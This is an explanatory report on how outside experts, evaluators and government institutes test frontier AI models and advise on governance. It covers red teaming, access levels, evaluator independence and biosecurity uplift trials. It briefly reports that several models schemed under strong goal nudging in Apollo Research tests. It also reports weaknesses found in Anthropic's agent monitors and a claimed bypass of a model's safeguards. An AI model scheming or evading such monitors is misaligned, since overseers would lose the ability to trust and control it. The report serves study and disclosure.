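# How think-tank researchers and outside evaluators assess frontier AI and advise on its governance

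## Who the outside experts are and how they reach decisions on AI

A handful of companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build the most capable general-purpose AI systems and supply most of what the public knows about the risks. Outside experts study, test or advise on these systems but are not on the companies' staff. They work for think tanks, non-profit laboratories, government institutes, campaign groups and universities. Their role has changed quickly. In 2022, OpenAI invited a few dozen outsiders to probe GPT-4 before its release. In October and November 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI announced that outside assessors would work inside the companies.

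A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability at the time. The company that trains it is its developer. An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards work, such as a set of programming tasks with a scoring rule. Red teaming is less structured and more adversarial. Testers try to make the model produce something harmful or unintended, so that the developer can find the fault before anyone exploits it. Developers usually publish a system card with a new model, which describes the testing, risks and safeguards. Outside testers' results often reach the public through these cards.

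### Five kinds of organisation

Policy think tanks produce research and advice for governments, mostly as reports, briefings and testimony. RAND, an American non-profit that grew out of research for the US Air Force, is one of the oldest. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University is newer. Helen Toner testified to a Senate subcommittee as one of CSET's directors about the gap between how people inside the leading AI companies talk about the technology and how others do (*Written testimony of Helen Toner*, 2024).

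Governments do rely on think tanks. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, 2026) traced citations among about 2 million US policy documents from 1998 to 2021. When government bodies cited documents that drew on scientific papers, they cited think tanks more often than any other kind of source, but for documents that didn't draw on science, they mostly cited one another. Congressional committees also favoured think tanks ideologically close to the party in control. The data end before ChatGPT and cover every field of policy, so the pattern may differ for AI.

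Evaluation organisations mainly test models or assess developers' safety practices. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a non-profit, studies AI agents (models that carry out computer tasks by themselves) to learn whether developers are on track to lose control of them. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly pursues aims its developers did not intend. Its *Scheming research* includes a December 2024 test of six frontier models, several of which schemed when testers strongly nudged them to pursue a goal. Such organisations publish reviews of companies' risk reports and their own measurements, and supply results for system cards.

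Government testing institutes do similar work as part of the state. The best known are the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI). Official status does not guarantee them much power. In October 2025, Transformer's *A deal not worth making* still listed formal authorisation for CAISI among the things safety advocates should seek from Congress. Institutes also have unequal roles in joint tests. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) examined three by an international network of ten institutes and found that those leading each exercise also ran the models. In the 2025 test of AI agents, Kenya's institute built tasks on fraud and phishing and translated test data into Kiswahili, but the records do not show it running a model.

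Advocacy groups want particular policies and gather evidence to support them. The Future of Life Institute (2025) sent developers a questionnaire that asked, among other things, which outsiders had tested their models before release, and published the replies. OpenAI named the US and UK institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the firm Pattern Labs, and said that outside assessors had received early versions of its o3 model. This record is useful, but it is OpenAI's own account.

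University centres produce papers, methods and public benchmarks (standard sets of test questions for comparing models). Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models runs the HELM benchmark, which scores many models on many measures. In *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026) count the centre as an evaluation provider, alongside independent laboratories and auditors.

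These categories overlap. CSET is a think tank inside a university. METR, a non-profit evaluator, works partly for governments: it receives money from UK AISI and has a contract to give the European AI Office technical help. Apollo Research tests models, offers a monitoring product and has sent its chief executive to testify in the Senate. Haven (2023), in *Written Statement of Janet Haven*, described her institute, Data & Society, as combining empirical research with policy and media work, which would fit at least two of the headings above. What a body did in a given case is often more informative than its category.

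### How much an outsider gets to see

Access heavily affects what an expert can conclude. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three kinds of access that developers can grant or withhold: contact with the model, information about it, and time.

Without a special arrangement, an outside expert can test only the public product. This is enough to check the safeguards that customers encounter. It is a poor guide to the underlying model's abilities, because filters and refusals hide them and usage limits may prevent the tester from running enough trials for sound statistics. The tester also can't find any dangers until after the product has been released.

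A developer may instead let a tester use an early version of a model through an interface before release. The tester sends inputs and reads outputs but cannot see the model's internal workings, which is called black-box access. Sometimes the developer switches off the safety filters or supplies a "helpful-only" version, without the training that teaches a model to refuse. The tester can then estimate how much protection the safeguards add. If the model succeeds at a task, that is strong evidence that it has the ability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks the ability, because a different prompt or better tools might have led it to succeed.

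The time testers are given also limits what they can do. The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which sets out how developers can meet their duties under the EU AI Act, treats 20 business days as appropriate for most model evaluations. Apollo Research and UK AISI had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. Charnock and colleagues observe that testers with three weeks or less usually have to rely on existing tests and cannot design new ones or repeat failed runs.

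Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers may let testers read the raw text. This text helps them distinguish a model that could not do a task from one that declined or held back, and it can expose dangerous plans that never reach the final answer. Researchers are still studying how far it can serve as evidence. One of the four questions in Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), on its work inside OpenAI, is whether reasoning about subversion would be detectable.

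Testers can have different degrees of access to a model's internals. With partial, or grey-box, access, they might see the probability the model gives to each possible next word, or train the model further on chosen data. If a model gives a particular harmful answer once in 10,000 attempts, a tester who collects 1,000 answers has less than a one-in-ten chance of seeing it, but one who can read the probabilities can calculate how likely that answer is. Further training can bring out abilities that the developer's safety training suppressed, which gives a firmer upper estimate of what the model can do.

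Full, or white-box, access also lets testers see the model's internal activity and the signals used to train it. They can look for patterns associated with lying, or alter the internal state and see what changes. Charnock and colleagues consider this access the most accurate basis for an assessment but also the greatest security risk, because an evaluator could reconstruct parts of the model. Not all papers use these labels the same way. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) uses "grey-box" to mean having the logs and settings of a deployed system, and its typical black-box investigator is an outside regulator who arrives after an incident.

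An outside expert needs access to a company's records and staff to assess how it behaves. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses the term "outside-the-box" for access to information such as source code, training details, logs and internal documents. It notes that this access is still rare and at the developer's discretion. When METR reviewed a pilot risk report by Anthropic, it received existing internal papers and written answers to its questions, and it interviewed key employees.

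Such evidence lets an assessor judge whether safeguards work as the company claims, including safeguards on models it uses only internally. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) cites a March 2026 trial in which one METR employee spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its own agents and found several previously unknown weaknesses. Questioning the public product could not have revealed them.

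### From a test to a clause in a law

METR tests how much work an AI agent can do unaided. It gives agents tasks and measures each task's length by how long skilled people need to complete it. It then uses the agents' success rates to estimate a "time horizon", the length of task that an agent completes half the time. OpenAI included this test in the outside assessments of GPT-5, under its practice of letting outsiders test early versions before release.

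The developer normally sees the results before the public does. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), METR first wrote a private report for each participating company. The companies approved which non-public facts it could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. A system card condenses the outside evaluators' findings further and places them among the developer's own tests.

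Press coverage tends to drop qualifications or move them down the page. In November 2026 METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' ability to do "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* opened with the broader claim that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly. The restriction to well-specified tasks came later in the article, as did the uncertainty and disagreement within METR's team.

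Evidence about what AI agents can do does not by itself settle which policy remedy is right. Krishnan (2026), in *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*, reports that METR's president, Chris Painter, told a Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026 that agents can complete tasks that would take human experts days. Painter wanted companies and government to disclose more about capabilities, safeguards and incidents. Several lawmakers agreed, but the chairman, Josh Hawley, pressed for product liability instead.

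When a finding reaches a statute or code, it usually appears as a duty, without the original measurement. The EU Code requires its signatories to have qualified independent evaluators test their models. Illinois' SB 315 requires large frontier developers to hire a third party each year to audit their compliance with the law. In September 2026, California enacted the first state law on how independent auditors evaluate AI products, according to The Business Times' *US lawmakers call for new AI rules after Anthropic researchers’ safety warnings*.

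The EU Code dates from 2025 and the California law came three weeks before Painter testified, so his testimony cannot have produced either. Tests do influence rules, but the steps between them seldom happen in order, and a clause can rarely be traced to a single test.

### What independence consists of

Adan and colleagues call an evaluation independent when evaluators can use their own judgement about methods and meaning, and can communicate their findings, without undue influence from the developer or from whoever supplies the computers and model access. They add that evaluators need the means to run and repeat tests, and enough continuity to keep going. In practice the matter comes down to five questions, and an organisation may do well on one and badly on the next:

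- Who pays?
- Who grants access?
- Who decides what to publish?
- Who may hire the expert next?
- Does the expert share the outlook of the people under assessment?

Payment is the most familiar concern, since an evaluator who depends on a developer's fees has a reason to please that developer. METR accepts no funding from AI companies and no donations from employees of frontier developers. But it still depends on developers for large amounts of free model access, which they can withdraw.

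Adan and colleagues, drawing on earlier work on industry influence over research, describe the result as pressure to avoid findings that might jeopardise future access, even without censorship. Companies can also control specific parts of an assessment. OpenAI, for example, selects the employees Apollo Research may speak to, which Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) criticised, although OpenAI says that assessors can ask to talk to others.

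Even a single company can give some outside assessors more freedom to publish than others. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes three tiers of outside assessor at Anthropic. Assessors on the lowest tier need the company's permission to publish, while those on the middle tier don't and also receive more information. METR is the only assessor on the top tier, and its access is close to an employee's. Anthropic cannot block METR's reports but may ask it to remove certain narrow categories of information, such as customer data.

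Conflicts of interest over future employment are harder to observe, because an assessor who hopes to join a developer may soften a judgement without noticing. One remedy is a cooling-off period after an assessment, during which the assessor may not take certain jobs. Charnock, Williams and colleagues propose such periods chiefly to protect companies' secrets. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them under the same heading as conflict disclosures. A rule that stops assessors from taking secrets to a rival may still let them work for the company they just assessed.

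Outlook is the least tangible of the five. METR's stated mission rests on the view that humanity could lose control of advanced AI, and many safety researchers at the developers share that view. After METR's November 2026 report on the pace of work at Anthropic, the company's co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that METR had had "complete independence" and that many of its conclusions matched his own (reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). Their agreement doesn't show whether both sides read the evidence correctly or started from similar assumptions about which evidence mattered.

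Before a Senate forum in 2023, Hodan Omaar of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, told Axios that policymakers should stay clear-eyed about doomsday scenarios (ITIF, 2023).

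## Experts invited by companies to probe new models

OpenAI has invited outside specialists to test its systems since early 2022, when some tried its image generator, DALL-E 2. The team it assembled for GPT-4 later that year is unusually well documented because OpenAI published a long account of the testing and more than a dozen testers talked to the press.

### The GPT-4 red team

OpenAI began recruiting outside experts in August 2022, the month GPT-4 finished training. OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* puts their number at more than 50. The company approached people with research or industry experience in areas where earlier models had shown risks or where users' interest was growing. These included chemistry, biological and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, disinformation, law, education and healthcare.

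The work was part-time. In *OpenAI's red team*, Murgia (2023) reported that each expert spent 10 to 40 hours on the model over several months, and that most of her interviewees received about $100 an hour. A tester paid at that rate would have earned $1,000 to $4,000. Together, 50 testers would have spent 500 to 2,000 hours on GPT-4. The University of Rochester's *GPT-4 Is Here* (2023) also reports that OpenAI paid the university's chemical engineer Andrew White to try to make the platform do something bad. Some members of OpenAI's red teams decline payment, according to Sherwood News, which interviewed four of them in 2024 for *The crash test dummies for new AI models*.

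OpenAI asked the experts to probe the model, attack it and give general feedback, and it left them considerable freedom. Nathan Labenz, who co-founded a video-editing startup, later published an email in which the company also encouraged him to explore possible new features and products, which sounds more like a customer preview than a security test. Others had narrower subjects. Maarten Sap of Carnegie Mellon University examined how the model portrayed different genders. Roya Pakzad, who runs a non-profit on technology and human rights, compared its answers in English and Farsi and found more invented names, numbers and events in Farsi.

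The testers found that GPT-4 could draft convincing phishing emails and explain some software flaws, but was poor at exploiting those flaws. It could gather hard-to-find public information about weapons and explain it to a non-expert, but its answers were often vague or wrong, especially the longer ones. The testers could not get it to design new biochemical substances.

OpenAI used the findings to choose further research and to decide which automatic tests to build. It also added the testers' prompts to the data that trained the model to refuse harmful requests. Lauren Kahn of the Council on Foreign Relations and other security testers noticed that the answers became considerably safer over the months, although Pakzad still found overt stereotypes in later versions. Murgia wrote that the testing had allowed OpenAI to ensure that alarming results in chemistry would not appear in the public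 product. OpenAI claimed only that it had reduced the risk in many areas, and said that many risks remained. By its measurements, GPT-4's tendency to respond to requests for disallowed content was 82% lower than GPT-3.5's. That figure reflects all the safety work on the model, so the red team's share of the improvement is unknown.

It is hard to tell how many of the testers came from think tanks, because the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), to which OpenAI appended the system card, lists 41 testers but not their employers. Murgia gives affiliations for 14. Two worked at policy think tanks: Kahn, and Heather Frase of CSET. Two more, Pakzad and Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, ran non-profits. Another four worked at university research institutes or centres, such as the Oxford Internet Institute. At least two testers therefore came from think tanks on a strict definition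 and at least eight on a broad one, but the totals could be higher because Murgia does not give affiliations for the other 27.

OpenAI acknowledged that its selection of testers favoured people with higher education or industry experience, and that most had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It thought this had probably influenced how they interpreted risks and tested the model's politics and values. Boru Gollo, a lawyer in Nairobi, was the only African tester. He told Murgia that the model had once answered him as though it were a white person, making prejudiced remarks about particular groups.

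### What individual experts concluded

Frase, a specialist in operational tests of major defence systems, examined whether GPT-4 could help people commit crimes. Her main point was that any test before release has limits. She told Murgia that things behave differently in real use and that the risks would grow as more people used the technology. She therefore wanted a public ledger of incidents involving language models, similar to the systems for reporting consumer fraud. CSET repeated this proposal in its summary of the interview.

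Kahn studies how military uses of AI might lead to unintended conflict. She spent about 10 hours with the model, mostly with a version that lacked safety measures, and looked at hacking, disinformation and data corruption in military systems. She told Murgia that she had not expected such detailed instructions on cyberattacks. But she told Gaulkin (2023), in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do bad things*, that GPT-4 was "just another tool" for malicious people and wasn't that scary. The two statements are compatible, since a detailed answer may add little to what an attacker could find elsewhere.

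White was more worried. GPT-4 had suggested a compound that could act as a chemical weapon and, when connected to outside tools, a place to make it. He expected the technology to speed up chemistry for everyone, including people with dangerous aims. He and Kahn disagreed partly because he had connected the model to other software, while her reassurance applied to GPT-4 by itself. She said the question would need another look if someone connected it to other systems. Hendrycks had the same concern about the plug-ins OpenAI released soon after GPT-4, and called for much more robust safety tests before AI could act on the internet.

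John Burden, of Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk, commented on the results for Gaulkin's article but is not listed among the testers. He doubted that research was the biggest obstacle for someone seeking weapons of mass destruction, and thought the model's more worrying effect was to save such a person time. He was more concerned that the version without safeguards might leak, because people with enough resources could then train it further on harmful material. Burden had signed an open letter calling for a pause in developing more powerful models, but he praised the system card's detail. He also warned that internal testing can put pressure on organisations to hide bad results.

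Aviv Ovadya of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center thought red teaming was too narrow because it mostly protects the system itself. In Marketplace's *GPT-4 needs more robust testing, “red team” member says* (2023), he explained that GPT-4 could also damage things outside OpenAI's control, such as public trust. He proposed "violet teaming", in which people would use the technology to defend the institutions it threatened, for example by building tools to detect fraud or manipulation. They would need access before the public had it. Ovadya also wanted randomly selected citizens to help decide what companies should release, because he trusted neither the companies alone nor unrestricted access to get this right.

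None of these judgements rests on a controlled comparison. The testers tried a set of weapons-related questions on both GPT-4 and ordinary search engines, and OpenAI reported that GPT-4 shortened the research, in some cases by several hours, without loss of accuracy. But OpenAI did not say in its report how many questions were asked or how many people took part, and it did not mention a separate group that attempted the same work without the model.

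This is a serious gap, because OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people without formal scientific training. The testers were experts who could recognise a wrong answer, while a novice might follow it, particularly as the inaccurate answers often looked persuasive. On the other hand, a novice might gain more than an expert from a clear explanation. To find out which effect is larger, researchers would have to run an uplift trial, comparing how similar people do on the same task with and without the model. Without one, nobody could say whether GPT-4 raised a would-be attacker's chances of success, or by how much.

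### How OpenAI runs an external red team

OpenAI used outside testers on several more models before publishing its general method in November 2024. *OpenAI’s Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes the decisions behind each "campaign", its term for a test of a particular model or subject.

OpenAI's staff set the initial scope of the testing based on the new abilities they expect the model to have, what went wrong with earlier models and how people are likely to use it. Ideally, they write down the risk in each area, who might suffer from it and who might cause it. For GPT-4, the priorities included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the model's ability to act by itself. For the image generator DALL-E 3, misleading pictures and bias mattered more. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) explains that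 the outside experts can refine or widen the scope, but they join after staff have set the first priorities. The team may therefore lack a specialist who could raise a risk that nobody at the company has thought of.

OpenAI also chooses the testers, based on the scope. Ahmad and colleagues recommend variety in profession, education, gender, age, location and language. The company seems to have acted on the criticism of its GPT-4 team, or at least on its own doubts about it. The *GPT-4o System Card*, for a model released in 2024, reports more than 100 external testers, who spoke 45 languages between them and had backgrounds in 29 countries. Wider recruitment still doesn't remove conflicts of interest. Many testers have their own research or business projects, and early access to a model may give them an advantage over competitors.

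OpenAI also decides which version of the model the testers receive. Results from an early version may become obsolete as the model changes, and a nearly finished version is better for checking whether the safeguards hold. One tester told Sherwood News they received five or six successive versions of GPT-4o over three months. The GPT-4 experts worked with early versions and precursors of the released model, so their findings do not directly apply to the product customers used.

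The company also supplies the instructions and the means of access. Testers who can connect their own programs to the model can send it many prompts automatically. Those who use ordinary ChatGPT see roughly what a customer would see. A purpose-built platform can show testers several answers side by side.

Testers then report their findings, usually in a format that OpenAI prescribes. A typical entry contains the prompt, the model's answer, the type of harm, a severity rating and the tester's reasons for that rating. This format is better suited to fixing individual faults than to judging overall whether the model is safe enough to release. Ahmad and colleagues do not describe any role for the testers in the release decision.

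After the campaign, OpenAI's staff compare the examples with company policy to decide whether the model broke a rule, whether they need a new rule and whether to change the model's behaviour. They also turn some of the prompts into automatic tests for later models. After the DALL-E 3 campaign, for instance, they used GPT-4 to generate more prompts like the testers' and to check that the system refused or rewrote any that broke company policy. Testers of GPT-4o found that its voice mode sometimes imitated the user's voice by accident, so OpenAI built a safeguard and a test for it.

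Ahmad and colleagues argue that outside experts make the results more trustworthy by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest. The experts bring knowledge the company lacks, and most of those who spoke to Sherwood News thought OpenAI had listened to them and fixed the problems they found. But OpenAI selects them, pays many of them and controls every step from the scope of the testing to the use of the findings. Ahmad and colleagues themselves want red teaming combined with thresholds set by outsiders and some way to hold companies accountable for the risks testers discover.

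Confidentiality agreements further limit what the public can learn. OpenAI usually asks testers to sign one covering certain details of the weaknesses they observe. Two of Sherwood News' four interviewees stayed anonymous because of the agreement. Testers can evidently still share general opinions. Frase, Kahn and many others gave interviews under their own names, and Labenz talked about his experience at length in the podcast episode *OpenAI's GPT-4 Discussion with Red Teamer Nathan Labenz and Erik Torenberg*. But none of the testers Gaulkin contacted disclosed details of the specific weapons tests.

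Some of this secrecy is justified, because a published technique could help someone misuse the model. Sarah Shoker, an OpenAI researcher who worked on the weapons tests, said that the company had tried to inform well-meaning readers without informing bad actors. But other researchers cannot repeat the tests or tell whether the company withheld a result because it was dangerous or because it was embarrassing.

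System cards fill only part of the gap. The GPT-4 card showed harmful answers from an early version beside the released version's replies to the same prompts. By late 2024, according to Sherwood News, OpenAI was disclosing such behaviour in less detail and concentrating instead on four categories of catastrophic risk, each rated from low to critical.

### Testing without an invitation

Frase argues for testing models in real use, but most of the people who could do so have no invitation from the developer. In March 2024, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues pointed out in *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* that the terms of service of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Midjourney and others prohibited much of the necessary research. Companies typically forbid users to bypass safeguards or generate abusive material, but researchers have to attempt both to test whether the safeguards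 work.

Longpre and colleagues knew of researchers who had lost accounts with OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney while doing public-interest work. They withheld most of the details to protect the researchers. In the one case they describe, Midjourney repeatedly suspended the account of Reid Southen, an artist and co-author of the paper, who had found that its image generator had a plagiarism problem. Suspensions without refunds can quickly cost researchers hundreds of dollars and may also cut them off from a model they need for other projects.

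Researchers also feared lawsuits under US laws against unauthorised computer access and bypassing copyright protection. OpenAI had just argued, in its copyright dispute with the New York Times, that the newspaper's research into its model amounted to hacking. It is less clear how much research such fears have prevented. The evidence comes from informal discussions among the authors and their colleagues, all of whom had chosen to do this kind of work. They concede that the sample excludes people whom the risks deterred altogether.

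In their view, invited red teams and special access programmes were no substitute. Companies choose who takes part, often leave applicants without an answer and may favour people who share their values or know their staff. The authors instead proposed two voluntary commitments that would cover anyone who follows the rules.

The first was a legal safe harbour, in which a company promises not to sue researchers who act in good faith and follow its policy on reporting flaws. Researchers would have to protect other people's data, avoid disrupting the service, report problems promptly and keep sensitive details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Its promise would cover only civil claims, so the authors asked governments to consider protecting researchers from prosecution.

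A technical safe harbour would protect researchers' accounts. Universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance and take responsibility for any misuse. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but commit to a transparent appeals process and restore accounts it had suspended by mistake.

Longpre and colleagues accept that developers' restrictions have a legitimate purpose. They deter malicious users, some of whom might pose as researchers if research were exempt. Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour protects only people who can show afterwards that they followed the rules, so malicious users would gain nothing from it. This answer works better for lawsuits than for account suspensions, because a company can take months to decide whether to sue but must decide whether to block an account while the requests are still arriving. Longpre and colleagues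 recognise that it is difficult to tell researchers from malicious users without significant cost to developers, and they look to independent reviewers for help. They also expect that some companies will not want to share control over access.

Before the proposal appeared, OpenAI responded to a draft by extending its existing protection for security researchers to cover "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research", although the exact scope remained unclear. Cohere, another developer, allowed stress tests and adversarial attacks if testers disclosed the flaws appropriately, but made no explicit legal promise, according to the authors' summary for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Meta and Anthropic protected only conventional security research, such as work on unauthorised account access, and reserved the right to decide who was acting in good faith.

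Weaknesses that outsiders find in a released model can have large consequences. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to bar foreign nationals from its new models Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic switched both off for everyone in response. Sherwood News reported that officials had cited a possible way to bypass Fable 5's safeguards, and that Anthropic considered the bypass narrow. The Wall Street Journal traced the order to conversations between officials and the chief executive of Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic. Amazon's researchers said they had evaded some of the model's restrictions. Few independent researchers could have taken such a finding directly to senior officials, and under terms like those of 2024 they would have risked losing their accounts to obtain it.

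## Trials with people and surveys of experts

Since OpenAI's red team tested GPT-4, research organisations have run uplift trials, which compare people with and without access to a model. They have also surveyed dozens or hundreds of experts at a time and checked their forecasts against what happened. Either method provides firmer evidence than one expert's impression, although the numbers are easy to misread.

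### RAND's study of attack planning

*The Operational Risks of AI in Large-Scale Biological Attacks* (Mouton, Lucas and Guest, 2024) describes an early RAND trial of language models available in the summer of 2023. Teams of three researchers played malicious groups planning a biological attack. In each of four scenarios, one team could use only the internet, while two others also had a language model, a different one for each team. The organisers assigned the teams at random. All 12 teams had seven weeks, and up to 80 hours of work per member, to write a plan.

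Eight specialists, four in biology and four in security, scored the plans from 1 (unworkable) to 9 (flawless). They scored separately, met for two days to hear the reasons for the highest and lowest scores, and then scored again. RAND combined the biological and operational scores by taking the square root of their product, because an attack fails if either its biology or its operation fails. A plan with a 9 and a 1 would get 3, rather than the ordinary average of 5.

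Plans written with a model averaged 3.30, and those written without one averaged 3.52. The difference was not statistically significant. Its p-value was 0.64, meaning that if the models had no effect, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about 64% of the time. Researchers usually require a figure below 5%. Mouton and colleagues concluded that the models of the time could not help with planning such an attack.

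The study provides limited evidence. It used 45 researchers, but its main comparison rests on 12 plans, only four of them written without a model. The reported statistics imply a margin of error of about one point either way, so the models might have lowered scores by a little over a point or raised them by nearly one.

Differences between teams mattered more. RAND added a team skilled at getting round models' safeguards, and that team's plan scored 5.24, against 3.57 for the internet-only team on the same scenario. RAND attributed the higher score mostly to the team's careful reading of published research. The comparison is rough, because the extra team finished late and only four specialists scored its plan. They also did not hold the joint meeting that had lowered the other plans' scores by more than half a point on average.

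One of the two models also refused many of the teams' questions, so the study partly measured the safeguards.

RAND's *Does AI Increase the Operational Risk of Biological Attacks?* (2024), a newsletter for policy readers, introduced the study by asking whether someone could use language models to launch a large-scale attack, although the teams in the study had only planned such an attack. Walsh (2024), in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, thought RAND overstated its result in concluding that the models did not raise the risk of an attack by a non-state group. He pointed out that with many more participants, the same difference in scores could have been statistically significant.

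Walsh made a similar criticism of an OpenAI study from about the same time, which reported at most a mild uplift from GPT-4. Its researchers had applied a correction that raised the threshold for statistical significance, and Walsh said the result would have been significant without it.

Researchers later drew opposite conclusions from the available evidence. Sara Hooker of Cohere Labs and her co-authors judged that current models posed no immediate risk, though they also found the studies immature and often speculative. *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (Brent and McKelvey, 2025), which RAND itself published, argued that the danger was already real. Brent and McKelvey had questioned three models from 2024 and found the technical guidance accurate. In their view, earlier assessments relied too much on the protective effect of tacit knowledge, the practical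 skill people gain by doing something rather than reading about it. But their evidence was the text of the conversations, which could not establish whether someone could carry out the instructions.

### A laboratory trial with novices

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. Most of them work at Active Site, a non-profit that evaluates AI in biology. They recruited 153 people from the Boston area, mostly undergraduates, with at most two weeks' experience of the relevant laboratory methods. An independent statistician randomly assigned 76 to use only the internet and 77 to use the internet and AI models.

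The trial ran for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with 39 four-hour sessions. Participants worked alone and without instruction, using harmless materials, on five tasks that together resembled the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The AI group could use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the safety classifiers (filters that detect and block dangerous requests) switched off. Refusals were therefore much less of a problem than in RAND's study.

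Hong and colleagues also took precautions against bias. They registered their main measure before the work began and their analysis plan before they learned which group each participant was in. The staff who assessed the samples did not know the group assignments either.

The main measure was whether a participant completed all three core tasks. Four of the 77 people in the AI group did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 in the internet group (6.6%). The difference was far from statistically significant (p = 0.759).

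### Why nine successes settle so little

The AI group seems to have done slightly worse, but two more successes would have put it ahead. The ratio of the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are roughly consistent with the models cutting a novice's chance of success by three quarters, but also with them multiplying it by more than two and a half.

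The range is so wide because small counts vary a lot by chance. Suppose AI models doubled the true success rate, from 4% to 8%. On average, about three of 76 people would succeed without the models and about six of 77 with them. But in nearly one in five such trials, the AI group would have no more successes than the other group.

The difference also had to be very large to count as significant. With five successes in the internet group, the AI group would have needed 13 to pass the trial's test. Its success rate would then have been 17%, again more than two and a half times the internet group's.

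Statistical power is the probability that a trial will detect an effect of a given size if the effect exists. Hong and colleagues planned for 90% power, assuming that 18.8% of participants (about 14) would succeed with the internet alone and 40.4% (about 31) with AI. The tasks turned out to be much harder than they had assumed. At the 6.6% success rate they observed in the internet group, they calculated that the trial had about 36% power to detect a doubling of the odds of success, which would have raised the rate to about 12%. The power to detect a tripling of the odds was 73%.

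The organisers would need about 350 people in each group to have 90% power to detect a doubling of the success rate from 6.6% to 13.2%, according to a standard formula that roughly reproduces the trial's planned size. Easier tasks or more time would also help, because participants would succeed more often.

Hong and colleagues pooled successes and failures on all five tasks to learn more from their data. They estimated that AI made a novice 1.42 times as likely to succeed at a typical task. If the assumptions of their statistical model hold, there is a 95% probability that the true figure lies between 0.74 and 2.62 (the 95% credible interval), and an 85.5% probability that AI gives some benefit. But they chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a test fixed in advance.

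Other results also favored the AI group. It was ahead at 21 of 22 intermediate steps. Among people who attended nearly every session, 80% of the AI group succeeded at growing cells, one of the core tasks, compared with 62.5% of the internet group. This difference was statistically significant, but it was one of several comparisons and the analysis did not correct for that. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* reports both the lack of a significant advantage and the positive trend, so people on either side of the argument can cite it.

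The models' high scores on biology benchmarks had led many people to expect more. Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, perhaps because video is better at showing what to do with one's hands. The participants may also have been poor at using the models, since 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image. But those who used the models most did no better at growing cells, the only task for which Hong and colleagues could check this.

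A policymaker can be more confident about how many novices succeeded than about how much AI helped them. Four of 77 people succeeded, so the true rate for similar novices was probably between 2% and 13%. The models of mid-2025 had therefore not made this work easy for beginners. A real attacker might fare differently. The organisers made the work easier than a real project by supplying the laboratory and materials and splitting the work into separate tasks, but an attacker might have more than eight weeks or better tools built around the models. The trial included no experts, who might gain more from AI.

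The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, funded the work along with Sentinel Bio and the David and Lucile Packard Foundation. The Forum and Sentinel Bio each had a representative on the advisory board that authorised publication. The authors say the funders had no authority over design or implementation. They also thank employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind for help with both.

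Walsh foresaw in 2024 that company funding would invite suspicion, but that independent funding wouldn't by itself give researchers access to unreleased or modified models. RAND paid for its study from gifts and operating income, and its teams had to contend with refusals. But Hong and colleagues had the filters switched off for their trial, which the companies' own association helped fund.

### Newer models and tests on a screen

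*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect when novices worked only at a computer. On eight sets of tasks relevant to biosecurity, novices with AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. Scale, a company that supplies data to AI developers, published the study on its research site.

This figure and Hong's 1.42 measure different things. A correct answer completes a computer task, but in a laboratory the person still has to carry out the procedure, often over several days and without a mistake at any stage. The two results are therefore compatible, and together they suggest that AI helps novices more with analysis than with manual work. They also show that an uplift figure can mislead if it is quoted without the task it refers to.

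No laboratory trial of novices using models released in 2026 seems to have appeared yet. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review from September, still relies on the mid-2025 trial for its randomised evidence on laboratory work. Hong and colleagues published that trial's results six months after the last session, and the models were already becoming outdated while it ran. A co-author who works at METR counted four new frontier models released during the trial, in a post for METR (2026).

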